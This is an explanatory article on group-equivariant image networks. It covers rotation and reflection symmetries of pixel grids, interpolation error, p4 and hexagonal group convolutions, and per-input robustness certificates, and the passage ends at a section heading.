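# Group-equivariant image networks as guarantees against rotation, reflection and rescaling

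## Groups, pixel images and two kinds of guarantee

A group-equivariant neural network is an image network designed so that its features change in a fixed way under chosen transformations of the input, such as rotations or reflections. When the input image turns, the features turn with it, and pooling them at the end gives an output that stays the same. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) sets out the general construction as an extension of the convolutional networks that were already standard in image recognition. The stability comes from the architecture, not from what the network learned. How far this stability extends depends on the transformation, because a computer stores an image as a square grid of pixels, and a quarter turn maps that grid onto itself while a turn of ten degrees does not.

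In pathology, for example, a scanner makes a digital image of stained tissue on a glass slide. *Roto-Translation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lafarge, Bekkers and colleagues, 2020) calls the slide's global orientation "strictly arbitrary", since the surgeon's cut follows no fixed direction. A classifier that labels a patch of tissue malignant should therefore give the same label after a quarter turn, but ordinary networks may not. The usual remedy is to train them on many rotated copies of each image, which encourages stable answers but, as Lafarge and colleagues point out, does not guarantee them.

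### Four turns of a small image

The mathematics fits on an image of four pixels. Let x be the image with 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row, and let r stand for a quarter turn counterclockwise. Repeating r gives four images:

```
x       rx      r²x     r³x
1 2     2 4     4 3     3 1
3 4     1 3     2 1     4 2
```

A fourth turn brings back x. The turns r, r² and r³, together with the identity e that leaves every image alone, form a group. A group is a set of transformations that contains the identity, contains every composition of its members and contains an inverse for each. Here the inverse of r is r³, because one quarter turn followed by three more changes nothing. (Textbooks add a further condition, associativity, which composition of transformations always meets.)

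The group acts on images if its identity e leaves every image x unchanged, so ex = x, and if applying g and then h has the same effect as applying the composed element hg, so h(gx) = (hg)x for all members g and h. Quarter turns of a square pixel image satisfy this exactly because each one moves the stored numbers to new places without changing them.

The orbit of an image x is the set of all images reachable from it, Gx = {gx : g in G}. The orbit above has four members. An image with some symmetry of its own has a smaller orbit. For example, the image with top row 1, 0 and bottom row 0, 1 has an orbit of two, and a uniformly grey image has an orbit of one.

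A map Φ from images to features is equivariant if

Φ(gx) = g·Φ(x) for every image x and every g in G.

On the left someone transforms the image and then computes the features. On the right someone computes the features first and then transforms them, and the dot marks the rule by which g acts on features. That rule may differ from the rule for images, so long as it is fixed in advance and composes in the same way. A map that marks the brightest pixel is equivariant, for instance, because the mark travels with the pixel when the image turns. Invariance is the special case in which g does nothing at all to the output:

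f(gx) = f(x) for every image x and every g in G.

The sum of the pixel values is invariant because it is 10 for all four images, but the value of the top-left pixel changes from 1 to 2, then 4, then 3.

Averaging over the group turns any function h into an invariant one. Set f(x) = (1/|G|) Σ h(gx), where the sum runs over all g in G and |G| is the number of members. Replacing x with rx only reorders the terms, so the sum does not change. For the top-left pixel, the average is 2.5 at every point of the orbit. Pathologists' software often applies this method to a trained classifier by averaging its scores over all eight rotations and reflections of a patch, which takes eight times the computation. An equivariant network builds the same invariance into its layers. It usually keeps the intermediate layers equivariant and becomes invariant only at the last step because, as Cohen and Welling explain,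 once individual features are invariant, later layers cannot detect whether those features are in the right spatial arrangement.

### The groups in use, and what a convolution does

The four turns above form the group C_4. C_N is the group of N equally spaced rotations, and SO(2) is the group of all rotations of the plane. D_N adds reflections to C_N and so has 2N members. For example, D_4 consists of the eight symmetries of a square. Weiler and Cesa (2019) treat all these groups together in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*.

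These groups keep the centre of the image fixed, but objects in a photograph or a tissue sample also appear at different positions. The group p4 therefore combines quarter turns with translations by whole pixels, and p4m adds reflections. Three whole numbers describe any member of p4: the number of quarter turns and the number of pixels moved along each axis. Every member of p4 and p4m maps the infinite pixel grid onto itself, but a 45-degree turn, which belongs to C_8, does not. It puts pixels between grid points, so the software has to interpolate, that is, estimate values between pixels, and successive turns no longer compose exactly.

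An ordinary convolutional network already has one of these symmetries. A convolution slides a small filter ψ across the image and records at each position p how well the filter matches:

output(p) = Σ_q x(q) ψ(q − p), summed over all pixels q.

If the image is shifted by t, the output at p becomes Σ_q x(q − t) ψ(q − p). Renaming q − t as q gives Σ_q x(q) ψ(q − (p − t)), which is the old output at p − t, so the feature map has also moved by t. This derivation assumes that the filter is the same everywhere, and it does not cover what happens at the borders.

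Ordinary convolution is not equivariant to rotation. Cohen and Welling show that convolving a rotated image with a filter ψ gives the same result as convolving the original image with ψ rotated the opposite way, then rotating the output. For example, a filter that detects vertical edges misses them when the image is rotated by 90 degrees, because they are now horizontal. A network might by luck learn all four rotated copies of each filter, which would make the stack of feature maps as a whole equivariant, but nothing in an ordinary architecture requires this. Group convolution ensures it by applying every transformed copy of each filter.

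### For every image, or for every angle

Two statements about stability share the word "guarantee" and differ in their quantifiers. The architectural guarantee reads:

f(gx) = f(x) for every image x and every g in G.

The guarantee holds for any weights, so it applies before training starts and to images not yet taken. However, it covers only the transformations in G. A network that is invariant under C_4 may change its answer when an image is rotated by 45 degrees, or by 3 degrees. *Equi-ViT* (2026) compares a rotation-equivariant network for tissue images with other networks, one of which has built-in discrete rotations, and names this limit as the likely reason that network had trouble at intermediate angles.

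The per-input certificate fixes the image and lets the angle vary:

for this x and every angle θ in [a, b], the label of R_θ x equals the label of x.

Here R_θ x is the image x after rotation by θ, including interpolation. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) seek such certificates for networks that detect runways while an aircraft is landing. They count the property as proven when, over all the angles, a lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds an upper bound on the score of every other class. The result applies to one image and one set of weights, so another image needs its own computation and may fail.

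For a finite group, anyone can check a single image by running the classifier on all eight transformed copies of a patch. An interval contains infinitely many angles, and the label could change between two tested ones, so a certificate has to rest on an argument about the angles in between. The architectural guarantee also keeps every class score unchanged, while the certificate only requires that the same class keep the highest score, even if the scores change.

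How much drift a prediction tolerates depends on its margin, the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If c is the predicted class,

M(x) = f_c(x) − max f_j(x), with the maximum over all j other than c.

The label survives a transformation exactly when class c still scores higher than every other class afterwards. A large margin at x does not guarantee this by itself, because the scores might change steeply nearby. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change, shows formally that the distance over which the label is guaranteed not to change is proportional to the margin divided by that limit.

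Margins can still explain much of the stability that people observe. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (Chen, Foit and colleagues, 2026) compares nine large networks pretrained on tissue images with six general-purpose ones and a smaller network that is D_4-equivariant by design. The label from a single view matched the label from the eight-view average in 97.0 percent of cases for the tissue networks and 91.2 percent for the general-purpose ones. But the tissue networks' features were hardly more invariant to orientation. On a measure of how closely the features of the eight views point in the same direction, where 1 means perfect invariance, the tissue networks scored 0.953, the general-purpose networks 0.942, and the equivariant network about 0.999.

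The tissue networks differed from the others in how far their features lay from the boundary where the label changes. On the hardest of four datasets, that distance was smaller than the typical spread of the eight views in 9.9 percent of patches for the tissue networks and 33.9 percent for the others. Distance to the boundary predicted almost perfectly which labels would flip, while the size of the orbit in feature space predicted this little better than chance.

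Earlier work had looked only at the features. Elphick, Turajlic and Yang (2024), in *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?*, tested twelve pathology networks and found significantly greater invariance in those whose training had included rotated images. The two results are compatible, because a network's features can vary less under rotation with little effect on the label. Neither result is a guarantee. An agreement rate of 97 percent is an average over a test set, and the next patch may fall in the other three percent.

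### Stable answers and right answers

Invariance means that a classifier gives every image in an orbit the same label, but it doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. For example, a classifier that labels every image "benign" is perfectly invariant under every group in this section and would also pass any per-input certificate.

The restriction does harm when the true label varies within an orbit. Wang, Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023). A half turn leaves a 0 looking like a 0 but makes a 6 into a 9, so a classifier that is invariant under half turns must give the 6 and the 9 the same label and get one of them wrong. They prove that an invariant classifier minimises its error by choosing the most probable label in each orbit, and that the probability of the orbit's other labels is unavoidable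 error. In one of their examples, two images in the same orbit have different labels and occur with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, so no invariant classifier, however large, can have an error rate below 0.3.

So the choice of group is a claim about the task, which someone has to justify from outside the network. For this reason, *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) distinguishes the task's symmetry from the model's, and notes that ignoring rotation may suit outlining cell nuclei but not reading digits. The claim looks safe for tissue patches, but orientation is only part of what goes wrong there. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, the tissue networks were 7.2 percentage points less accurate on data without standardised stain colours than on the same kind of data with them, and averaging over all eight views recovered about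 0.3 points.

Certified accuracy is a measure that a constant classifier cannot cheat. It is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that also carry a per-input certificate:

certified accuracy = (number of test images both correct and certified) / (number of test images).

With ten equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 10 percent. Certified accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, and any figure for it should be reported with the range of transformations covered, because certifying rotations of up to three degrees is easier than certifying rotations of up to thirty. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) explains that when certificates rely on random sampling, certified accuracy cannot be computed exactly, so researchers report an approximate figure.

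### The main positions

Researchers disagree about which guarantee to pursue and for which transformations. Some, following Cohen and Welling, build in the exact grid symmetries p4 or p4m and exclude any transformation that moves pixels off the grid. Others, including Weiler and Cesa, use steerable filters, which are built from a fixed set of patterns that can be combined to produce each filter's rotated versions. This extends equivariance to finer rotations and to SO(2). Work on scale equivariance applies the same approach to enlarging and shrinking. Methods with relaxed or learned symmetry let the network depart from a symmetry where the data do not obey it. Randomized smoothing, used for example by Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, takes a vote over randomly transformed copies of an image and derives a certificate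 that holds with high confidence. Other researchers, including Cohen and colleagues, prefer verification with bounds. They enclose every version of an image that an interval of angles can produce and prove, without relying on chance, that the label is the same for all of them.

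## Why rotating a stored image is not a group action

The difficulty behind all of these positions is that a square pixel grid has few symmetries. *Noise Stability and Rotational Equivariance of Image-Induced Hamiltonian Spectra* (2026) notes that rotations of the plane map the grid onto itself only at multiples of 90 degrees.

For a quarter turn, a simple formula gives the new place of every pixel. In an image of n by n pixels, number the columns x and the rows y from 0, starting at the top left. The rule for a counterclockwise turn, in the form that Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, use, is

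(x, y) → (y, n − 1 − x).

A quarter turn maps whole-number pixel coordinates to whole-number coordinates, and no two pixels land in the same place. It therefore permutes the pixels and loses nothing, and quarter turns compose exactly at any image size, as they did on the four-pixel image.

When an image is rotated by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90°, most pixels land between grid points. *Lie Group Algebra Convolutional Filters* (2023) states formally that the action of the rotation group on images stored on a grid is not well defined for all rotations. Interpolation supplies the missing pixel values, but a small example shows that two successive rotations then need not give the same image as a single rotation by the combined angle.

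### One bright pixel, turned twice

Software usually computes a rotated image backwards. For each pixel p of the output, it finds the point of the original that the rotation would carry to p, and it estimates the image value at that point. Bilinear interpolation makes the estimate from the four surrounding pixels. If the point lies at (i + a, j + b), where i and j are whole numbers and a and b are between 0 and 1, the estimate is

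I(i + a, j + b) = (1 − a)(1 − b) x(i, j) + a(1 − b) x(i + 1, j) + (1 − a)b x(i, j + 1) + ab x(i + 1, j + 1).

The four weights sum to 1, and closer pixels get more weight. With zero padding, any pixel outside the frame counts as 0.

Take a 3 by 3 image that is black except for one pixel of value 1 just right of the centre. Put the origin at the centre pixel and count to the right and upwards, so that the bright pixel sits at (1, 0), and rotate by 45 degrees counterclockwise. The top-right corner pixel, (1, 1), gets its value from the point (1.414, 0). That point lies 0.414 beyond the bright pixel, so the corner receives 1 − 0.414 = 0.586. The top-centre pixel gets its value from (0.707, 0.707), where the bright pixel has a weight of 0.707 × 0.293 = 0.207. The pixel right of centre receives the same amount. Here is the image at each stage, with a single 90-degree rotation for comparison:

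```
original      45° once               45° twice                90° once
0  0  0       0  0.207  0.586        0.121  0.379  0.121      0  1  0
0  0  1       0  0      0.207        0.043  0      0.043      0  0  0
0  0  0       0  0      0            0      0      0          0  0  0
```

In the second rotation, the top-centre pixel again gets its value from the point (0.707, 0.707). That value is half of the corner's value plus 0.207 of each neighbouring edge pixel's value, or 0.5 × 0.586 + 2 × 0.207 × 0.207 = 0.379. A single 90-degree rotation would give 1. A larger frame would not change the 0.379, because every pixel that contributes to it lies inside the 3 by 3 image. The frame does affect the total brightness, which drops from 1 to 0.707. About 0.2 of the loss would have landed in a pixel above the top edge. The rest is lost because the weights used to compute each output pixel sum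 to 1, but the weights given to one input pixel across the whole output need not.

Rotating back fails too. If the second rotation goes 45 degrees clockwise, the original bright pixel comes back as 0.379 instead of 1, so the rotation by −45 degrees is not the inverse of the rotation by 45 degrees. Fischer and colleagues measure such failures by the composition error

ε(β, γ, x) = R_β R_γ x − R_(β+γ) x,

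whose length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is about 0.65 in this example. They also point out what the error does to certificates. Suppose someone receives a rotated image x′ and proves that its label survives every further rotation of up to 30 degrees. The proof does not cover the original x, even if x′ is only 10 degrees away from it, because no rotation of x′ gives x back. Some certification methods therefore put a bound on ε and make the classifier tolerate errors of that size.

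Some image transformations avoid this problem. In *TSS*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) sort transformations by whether two applications always equal one application with some other parameter. Gaussian blur meets this condition, because blurring twice equals blurring once by a larger amount. But blur has no inverse within the set, so it gives only a semigroup, a set of transformations that compose but need not have inverses. Two bilinear rotations do not always equal a single one. Li and colleagues place bilinear rotation and rescaling in a separate class that needs its own treatment of interpolation error.

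Exact invariance to interpolated rotations is undesirable because it would make a network ignore most of the image. In the 3 by 3 example, suppose a continuous score f satisfies f(R_45 x) = f(x) for every image x. The score of any ordinary network is continuous. Then f also keeps its value however many times the rotation is repeated. Each rotation leaves the centre pixel unchanged and replaces each of the other eight with a weighted sum in which the non-central pixels have a total weight of at most 0.914. Repeating the rotation therefore shrinks the contribution of their original values towards zero, so f can depend only on the centre pixel. A per-input certificate avoids this problem because it concerns a single rotation of a given image, not repeated rotations.

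A single rotation does less damage to real images, though how much depends on the measure. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) compared 128 images of handwritten digits with their rotated copies, without any network. Its measure, centred kernel alignment, equals 1 when the pattern of similarities among the images stays the same. On a grid of 29 by 29 pixels, it was 1 at quarter turns and between 0.00011 and 0.00013 lower at the other angles tested. On a grid of 57 by 57, the shortfall was zero to five decimal places.

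These figures are less reassuring than they look, because Schlesinger and colleagues also found that the measure barely registers interpolation damage. A slight blur changes every image but leaves the similarities between images almost intact. Using a network with built-in discrete rotations, they directly compared the features obtained by rotating before the network with those obtained by rotating after it. The relative difference was zero at 90 degrees and 0.134 at about 115 degrees, where the alignment measure was still 0.9994.

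### Corners, padding and the circular mask

Besides introducing interpolation error, rotating a square image inside a fixed square frame moves the image's corners out of the frame and leaves empty triangles in the frame's corners. At 45 degrees, the overlap is a regular octagon that covers 83 percent of the frame, so 17 percent of the image is lost and padding fills an equal area. Rotating the image back cannot restore the lost corners, even with perfect interpolation.

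A network can also learn to recognise the angle from the triangles alone, because their size and shape change with every degree. If a test compares accuracy at different angles, part of any drop may come from the unfamiliar black corners. Edixhoven and colleagues observed that these corner artefacts worsened their networks' performance. To measure the effect of rotation alone, they set every pixel outside the largest circle that fits in the frame to 0, in training as well as in testing, so that the mask would not be new to the network at test time. Fischer and colleagues apply a similar circular mask before they estimate interpolation errors, and they add a slight blur to weaken the fine detail, where interpolation is least accurate.

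The mask works because a rotation about the centre maps the circle onto itself, and the black area outside looks the same at every angle. But the mask discards the corners of every image, even an unrotated one. This removes about 21 percent of the frame, which matters if a small tumour is there. The mask also doesn't change the interpolation inside the circle. In the 3 by 3 example, a circle of radius 1.5 pixels around the centre contains the midpoints of all nine pixels, so the top-centre value is still 0.379. Sharpness can also reveal the angle, since a 45-degree rotation softens an image and a quarter turn doesn't.

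If a larger picture is available, cutting out the patch after rotating works better than masking. The software described in *New insight on galaxy structure from GALPHAT I* (2010), which fits models to galaxy images, enlarges the image by a factor of √2 in each dimension before rotating it, leaving enough margin to trim off the empty corners. A pathologist's slide usually has more tissue around a patch that can provide this margin, but a photograph has no image data beyond its edge.

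### When resampling would lose nothing

Under the right conditions, interpolation can be perfect. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions, and an image is band-limited if it contains no waves above some frequency. The sampling theorem states that if all the waves stay below half a cycle per pixel along each axis, the pixel values on an unbounded grid determine the continuous image completely. The formula for recovering it is

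x(u, v) = Σ x(i, j) sinc(u − i) sinc(v − j), with sinc(t) = sin(πt)/(πt),

where the sum runs over all pixels of the grid.

Rotation adds a condition, because the waves turn with the image. A diagonal wave with 0.45 cycles per pixel along each axis is within the limit. After a 45-degree rotation, it runs along a single axis with 0.45 × √2 = 0.636 cycles per pixel, which exceeds the limit. Its samples then match those of a coarser wave with 0.364 cycles per pixel. This distortion, called aliasing, occurs when a signal is sampled too coarsely for its detail. To avoid it at every angle, the image's frequencies must lie inside a circle with a radius of half a cycle per pixel, not just inside the square.

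Given this condition, interpolated rotations do compose. Write D for the step that reconstructs the continuous image, T_θ for its rotation and S for sampling it on the grid, so that R_θ = S T_θ D. Then

R_β R_γ = S T_β (D S) T_γ D = S T_β T_γ D = R_(β+γ).

The middle step is valid because the rotated image T_γ D x is still band-limited within the circle, so sampling and reconstructing it changes nothing. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) derives a more general version that includes the camera's blur. In that version, rotations compose and have inverses if rotation leaves the set of frequencies the camera records unchanged and sampling causes no aliasing. The middle step fails for bilinear interpolation, which reconstructs a surface with creases along the grid lines, because sampling the rotated surface misses those creases.

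Real images do not meet the condition either. A sharp edge contains waves of every frequency. The lens removes the highest ones, but its cutoff need not be below half a cycle per pixel. Shocher lists this as a limit of his theory, along with noise-sensitive reconstruction and lenses whose blur varies across the picture. By a standard theorem of Fourier analysis, an image that is zero outside its frame cannot be band-limited unless it is zero everywhere. Files also round pixel values, usually to 256 levels per colour. *The eroding rotation* describes how a series of small rotations with rounded values gradually degrades a picture, usually beyond recovery, and warns digital archivists to avoid such rotations.

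### Choosing an interpolation

Nearest-neighbour interpolation takes the value of the closest pixel without mixing values. It works in the 3 by 3 example only by luck, as the bright pixel moves to the corner, then to the top centre, and keeps its value of 1. In a 5 by 5 image, a bright pixel two places to the right of the centre vanishes after one 45-degree rotation, because it is not the closest pixel to any of the points sampled for the output. The pixel one place right of the centre and one place down appears twice.

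Edixhoven and colleagues switched to bilinear interpolation because the nearest-neighbour method also affected their networks' performance. A finer grid does not always help either. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025) bounds the equivariance error of a kind of rotation-equivariant layer, and one term of the bound comes from sampling directions on a discrete grid. This term shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing under linear interpolation, but not under nearest-neighbour interpolation. The nearest-neighbour method has one advantage for verification, because an interval of angles yields only finitely many different images, which a program can check one by one.

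Fourier interpolation follows the sampling theorem as closely as a finite image allows. It usually relies on the fact that a rotation is a sequence of three shears, each of which slides the rows or the columns of the image by varying amounts:

```
[cos θ  −sin θ]     [1  −t] [1  0] [1  −t]
[sin θ   cos θ]  =  [0   1] [s  1] [0   1]     with t = tan(θ/2), s = sin θ
```

Rotating a two-dimensional image can be reduced to a series of one-dimensional shifts. *Convolution-based interpolation for fast, high-quality rotation of images* (1995) built its algorithms on this idea. In the Fourier domain, shifting a row by a fraction of a pixel changes the phase of each wave but not its strength.

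Shocher tested this on a crop of a photograph after removing its high frequencies and fading out its edges. He rotated it by 15 degrees, shifted it by a fraction of a pixel and then undid both steps. With bicubic interpolation, which uses 16 neighbouring pixels instead of four, the typical error in the central part was 0.0042 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one grey level in 256. With Fourier shears it was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic. The preparation matters because it brought the photograph close to the conditions of the sampling theorem.

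In a harder test, *Compression, Restoration, Re-sampling, Compressive Sensing* (2014) shows images after 18-degree rotations repeated 60 times with bilinear interpolation and 1,000 times with a high-order spline. It reports that only Fourier-type interpolation left no appreciable distortion. Fourier interpolation is slower than ordinary methods, though. *The Geneva Reduction and Analysis Pipeline for High-contrast Imaging of planetary Companions* (2015), which uses it to preserve the faint signal of planets near bright stars, needs six Fourier transforms on a double-size frame for each rotation. Fourier interpolation also produces ripples on images with hard edges.

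But an operation that loses no information is not necessarily a group action. *Mapping Image Transformations Onto Pixel Processor Arrays* (2024) performs the three shears by moving whole pixels on a chip with a processor for each pixel. If the frame is large enough, shears rounded to whole pixels only move values around, so reversing them restores the image exactly. Yet the rotations do not compose. Two 45-degree rotations move the bright pixel at (1, 0) first to (1, 1) and then to (0, 2), while a single 90-degree rotation moves it to (0, 1).

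Condat and Van De Ville, in *Fully Reversible Image Rotation by 1-D Filtering*, design filters for the shears that make rotation exactly reversible with fractional shifts as well. Their method supplies inverses, but a group action also requires that rotating by one angle and then another give the same result as rotating once by their sum. Shocher similarly notes about his own result that the reversibility of shears on a finite grid does not prove that they carry out an exact rotation.

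### Turning the file and turning the camera

When someone turns the camera, or the glass slide under a scanner, instead of rotating a stored file, the sensor samples the scene again. The corners show the real surroundings instead of padding, and the turn requires no interpolation. These turns also compose, because they act on the scene. Turning a camera by 45 degrees twice gives the same picture as turning it by 90 degrees once, apart from noise and any movement in the scene.

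However, no formula can compute the photograph taken after the camera turns from the one taken before. For example, stripes with 0.636 cycles per pixel and coarser stripes with 0.364 can produce identical pixel values when they run along the grid. After the camera turns by 45 degrees, both patterns fall within the sampling limit and their photographs differ, but the first photograph doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish them. So the claim that a label stays the same when the camera turns, which is about scenes, neither implies nor follows from the claim that it stays the same when software rotates the file, which is about arrays of numbers.

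Even at 90 degrees, rotating a stored image can give a different result from rotating the camera. Rotating the file by a quarter turn permutes its pixels exactly, but turning the camera by the same angle produces that permutation only if the two pixel grids line up, the blur is the same in both directions and there is no noise. In pathology, the arbitrary orientation comes from how the tissue lies on the slide, so a guarantee that is exact for rotations of the file holds only approximately for the physical rotations that matter in practice.

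Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) address camera motion in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, for uses such as runway detection and traffic signs. If a camera turns about its optical centre, each image point moves according to the matrix H = K R K⁻¹, where R is the rotation in space and K holds the focal length and the position of the image centre. A roll about the line of sight only rotates the picture, but a turn to the left or right changes the perspective.

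The geometry is exact for an ideal camera with known lens distortion. But Durand and colleagues compute the pixel values from a stored image, by finding where each new pixel came from and interpolating bilinearly. In one example, the pixel at (34, 47) takes its value from the point (34.4, 53.5). Their illustration fills the empty areas with black, though they note that other padding would look more realistic. The proof therefore covers the simulated images, and applies to a real camera only as far as those images match what its sensor would have recorded.

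## The case for exact symmetries of the pixel grid

Quarter turns and reflections of a square image only permute its pixels, and whole-pixel shifts do the same on an unbounded grid, so interpolation errors cannot affect a guarantee limited to these transformations. A designer can prove once that these transformations leave the scores unchanged for every image and every setting of the weights, so the proof still holds after retraining. Because quarter turns compose exactly, the guarantee also covers an image that someone has turned a hundred times.

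The transformations require almost no computation. Dieleman, De Fauw and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that software can produce all four rotations by transposing the array of pixels and flipping its rows or columns.

### The p4 convolution

An ordinary convolution moves a filter to every position. The p4 convolution of Cohen and Welling also turns it to every orientation. Write (p, k) for the member of p4 that makes k quarter turns about the origin and then moves everything by p. It sends pixel q to r^k q + p, and its inverse sends q to r^(−k)(q − p). The first layer, which researchers call the lifting layer, computes

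F(p, k) = Σ_q x(q) ψ(r^(−k)(q − p)), summed over all pixels q.

With k = 0 this is the ordinary convolution. With k = 1, 2 or 3 it is the same convolution with the filter turned k times. One filter therefore produces four feature maps, called orientation channels.

The next layer receives four channels, so its filter ψ₂ needs four planes, one for each value of j from 0 to 3:

F₂(p, k) = Σ_q Σ_j F(q, j) ψ₂(r^(−k)(q − p), j − k), with j − k counted modulo 4.

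To compute output channel k, the software rotates every plane of the filter by k quarter turns and shifts the planes k places along the cycle of channels. The shift is necessary because the channel number stands for a direction. Suppose a filter detects a vertical edge to the left of a horizontal one. After a counterclockwise quarter turn, it must detect a horizontal edge below a vertical one, so both the arrangement and the edge directions must change.

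This example shows how the lifting layer works. The filter below has weight 1 at its centre and weight 2 to the right, and the image x contains the same pattern. Pixels outside the frame count as 0.

```
filter ψ     image x      image rx
0 0 0        0 0 0        0 2 0
0 1 2        0 1 2        0 1 0
0 0 0        0 0 0        0 0 0

             k = 0     k = 1     k = 2     k = 3
from x       0 0 0     0 0 0     0 0 0     0 2 4
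             2 5 2     0 1 2     0 1 4     0 1 2
             0 0 0     0 2 4     0 0 0     0 0 0

from rx      4 2 0     0 2 0     0 2 4     0 4 0
             2 1 0     0 5 0     0 1 2     0 1 0
             0 0 0     0 2 0     0 0 0     0 0 0
```

Each channel adds twice the value of one neighbour to every pixel: the right neighbour for k = 0, the upper one for k = 1, the left one for k = 2 and the lower one for k = 3. Rotating the k = 0 map of x by a quarter turn gives the k = 1 map of rx. The same turn takes k = 1 to k = 2, k = 2 to k = 3, and k = 3 to k = 0. An ordinary convolution has only the k = 0 map, whose highest value drops from 5 to 4 when the image turns.

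### Why the equality holds for any weights

Cohen and Welling write both kinds of layer as one formula,

[F ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h F(h) ψ(g⁻¹h),

where h runs over the pixels in the lifting layer and over the members of the group in later layers. A transformation u moves the value at u⁻¹h to h, so (uF)(h) = F(u⁻¹h). Equivariance then takes five lines:

```
[(uF) ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h F(u⁻¹h) ψ(g⁻¹h)
              = Σ_h F(h) ψ(g⁻¹uh)            replace h with uh
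              = Σ_h F(h) ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹h)
              = [F ⋆ ψ](u⁻¹g)
              = [u(F ⋆ ψ)](g)
```

The pixel grid matters in the second line, where the change of variables requires uh to run through every pixel exactly once as h does. A quarter turn meets this condition, but a 45-degree turn sends most pixels to places that are not pixels. No line depends on the values in ψ, so the result holds before training as well as after it. When u is a quarter turn, u⁻¹(p, k) = (r⁻¹p, k − 1), so the formula contains both the rotation of each map and the cyclic shift of the channels seen in the example.

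The sums in the proof run over an unbounded grid, but the proof also holds for quarter turns about the centre of a square image with a black surround. If the network has layers that skip pixels, the image size must meet an additional condition.

The other parts of the network must also preserve the symmetry. A nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero preserves it because the same rule applies to every entry. A bias, a learned constant added to a feature map, must be the same for all four orientation channels. In the example, a bias of 1 on channel 0 alone would make the highest value 6 for x but 5 for rx. Cohen and Welling set the same condition for batch normalisation, which rescales feature maps during training.

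At the end, the network pools over all positions and orientations. Transforming the image only rearranges the entries F(g), so their sum and maximum stay the same. In the example, both images give a maximum of 5 and a sum of 32. A task such as outlining tumours needs a map instead of a single label, so *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) pools over orientations alone, which leaves a map that turns with the image.

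Cohen and Welling compared a network that pools over orientations after every layer with one that keeps the orientation channels until the end. On handwritten digits rotated by random angles, pooling after every layer gave an error rate of 3.21 percent, and keeping the channels gave 2.28 percent. An ordinary network of similar size had an error rate of 5.03 percent.

How many weights and multiplications a p4 layer needs depends on what the designer holds fixed. An ordinary layer with C input and C output feature maps and filters of n by n pixels has C²n² weights. A p4 layer with K filters has 4K²n² weights, so halving the number of filters (K = C/2), as Cohen and Welling do, leaves the number of weights unchanged. The layer then handles 2C channels and needs four times as many multiplications as the ordinary layer. If it handles only C channels (K = C/4), it needs the same number of multiplications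 as the ordinary layer and a quarter of the weights.

At the same time, Dieleman and colleagues built equivalent networks by rotating the feature maps instead of the filters, which is easier to program but requires square feature maps. They trained all their networks, including the ordinary ones, on randomly rotated photographs of plankton, which drift in any orientation. A rotation-equivariant network with 0.95 million weights had a test loss of 0.696, compared with 0.746 for an ordinary network with 0.82 million. An ordinary network with 2.84 million weights still did slightly worse than the equivariant one, at 0.704. Building in the symmetry therefore improved on augmentation alone here, at least for small networks.

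### Reflections and hexagonal pixels

For p4m, the layer also applies the mirror image of each rotated filter, which makes eight channels. Rotating the image cycles the channels as before, and mirroring it swaps them in pairs. The same proof holds because mirroring also permutes the pixels.

Adding reflections also assumes that an image and its mirror image should get the same label. In a plain typeface, a half turn makes a b into a q, so a network invariant under p4 cannot distinguish b from q, though it can still distinguish b from d. A network invariant under p4m must give b, d, p and q the same label. On a standard set of small photographs, Cohen and Welling reduced one architecture's error from 8.84 percent with p4 to 7.59 percent with p4m, but Dieleman and colleagues usually saw no practical benefit from reflections in preliminary tests.

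A square lattice allows no turns finer than 90 degrees, because a rotation about a pixel must send that pixel's right neighbour to one of the four pixels at distance 1. In a hexagonal lattice, every pixel has six nearest neighbours, so turns of 60 degrees are possible. No regular grid allows finer turns than these. If a rotation by an angle θ preserves a grid, its matrix in coordinates along the grid's own axes contains only whole numbers, so the sum of the diagonal entries is also a whole number. That sum equals 2 cos θ in any coordinates, so θ can only be 0, 60, 90, 120 or 180 degrees, in either direction.

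*HexaConv* (Hoogeboom, Peters and colleagues, 2018) built the group convolution for hexagonal pixels. It labels each pixel with three whole numbers that sum to zero, so a 60-degree turn maps (x, y, z) to (−z, −x, −y). Its groups p6 and p6m are the hexagonal counterparts of p4 and p4m. On satellite images in 30 classes, the error was 19.3 percent for an ordinary network, 17.8 percent for a hexagonal grid without built-in rotations, 10.7 percent for p4 and 8.7 percent for p6. On small photographs, the errors for p6 and p4 were 9.98 and 10.08 percent, within each other's margin of variation.

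The guarantee for sixth turns applies to the hexagonal array, however, and most image files have square pixels. Hoogeboom and colleagues resampled theirs by bilinear interpolation, so a 60-degree turn of the original file is only approximately a symmetry. Resampling also loses the exact quarter turns, because a hexagonal lattice does not have them. The half turn is the only rotation of the original file that can remain exact, and it does so if the sampling points lie symmetrically around the centre. Hexagonal networks therefore make most sense for sensors that already record on a hexagonal grid, and *HexagDLy* (2019) provides software for that case.

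### Averaging a finished classifier

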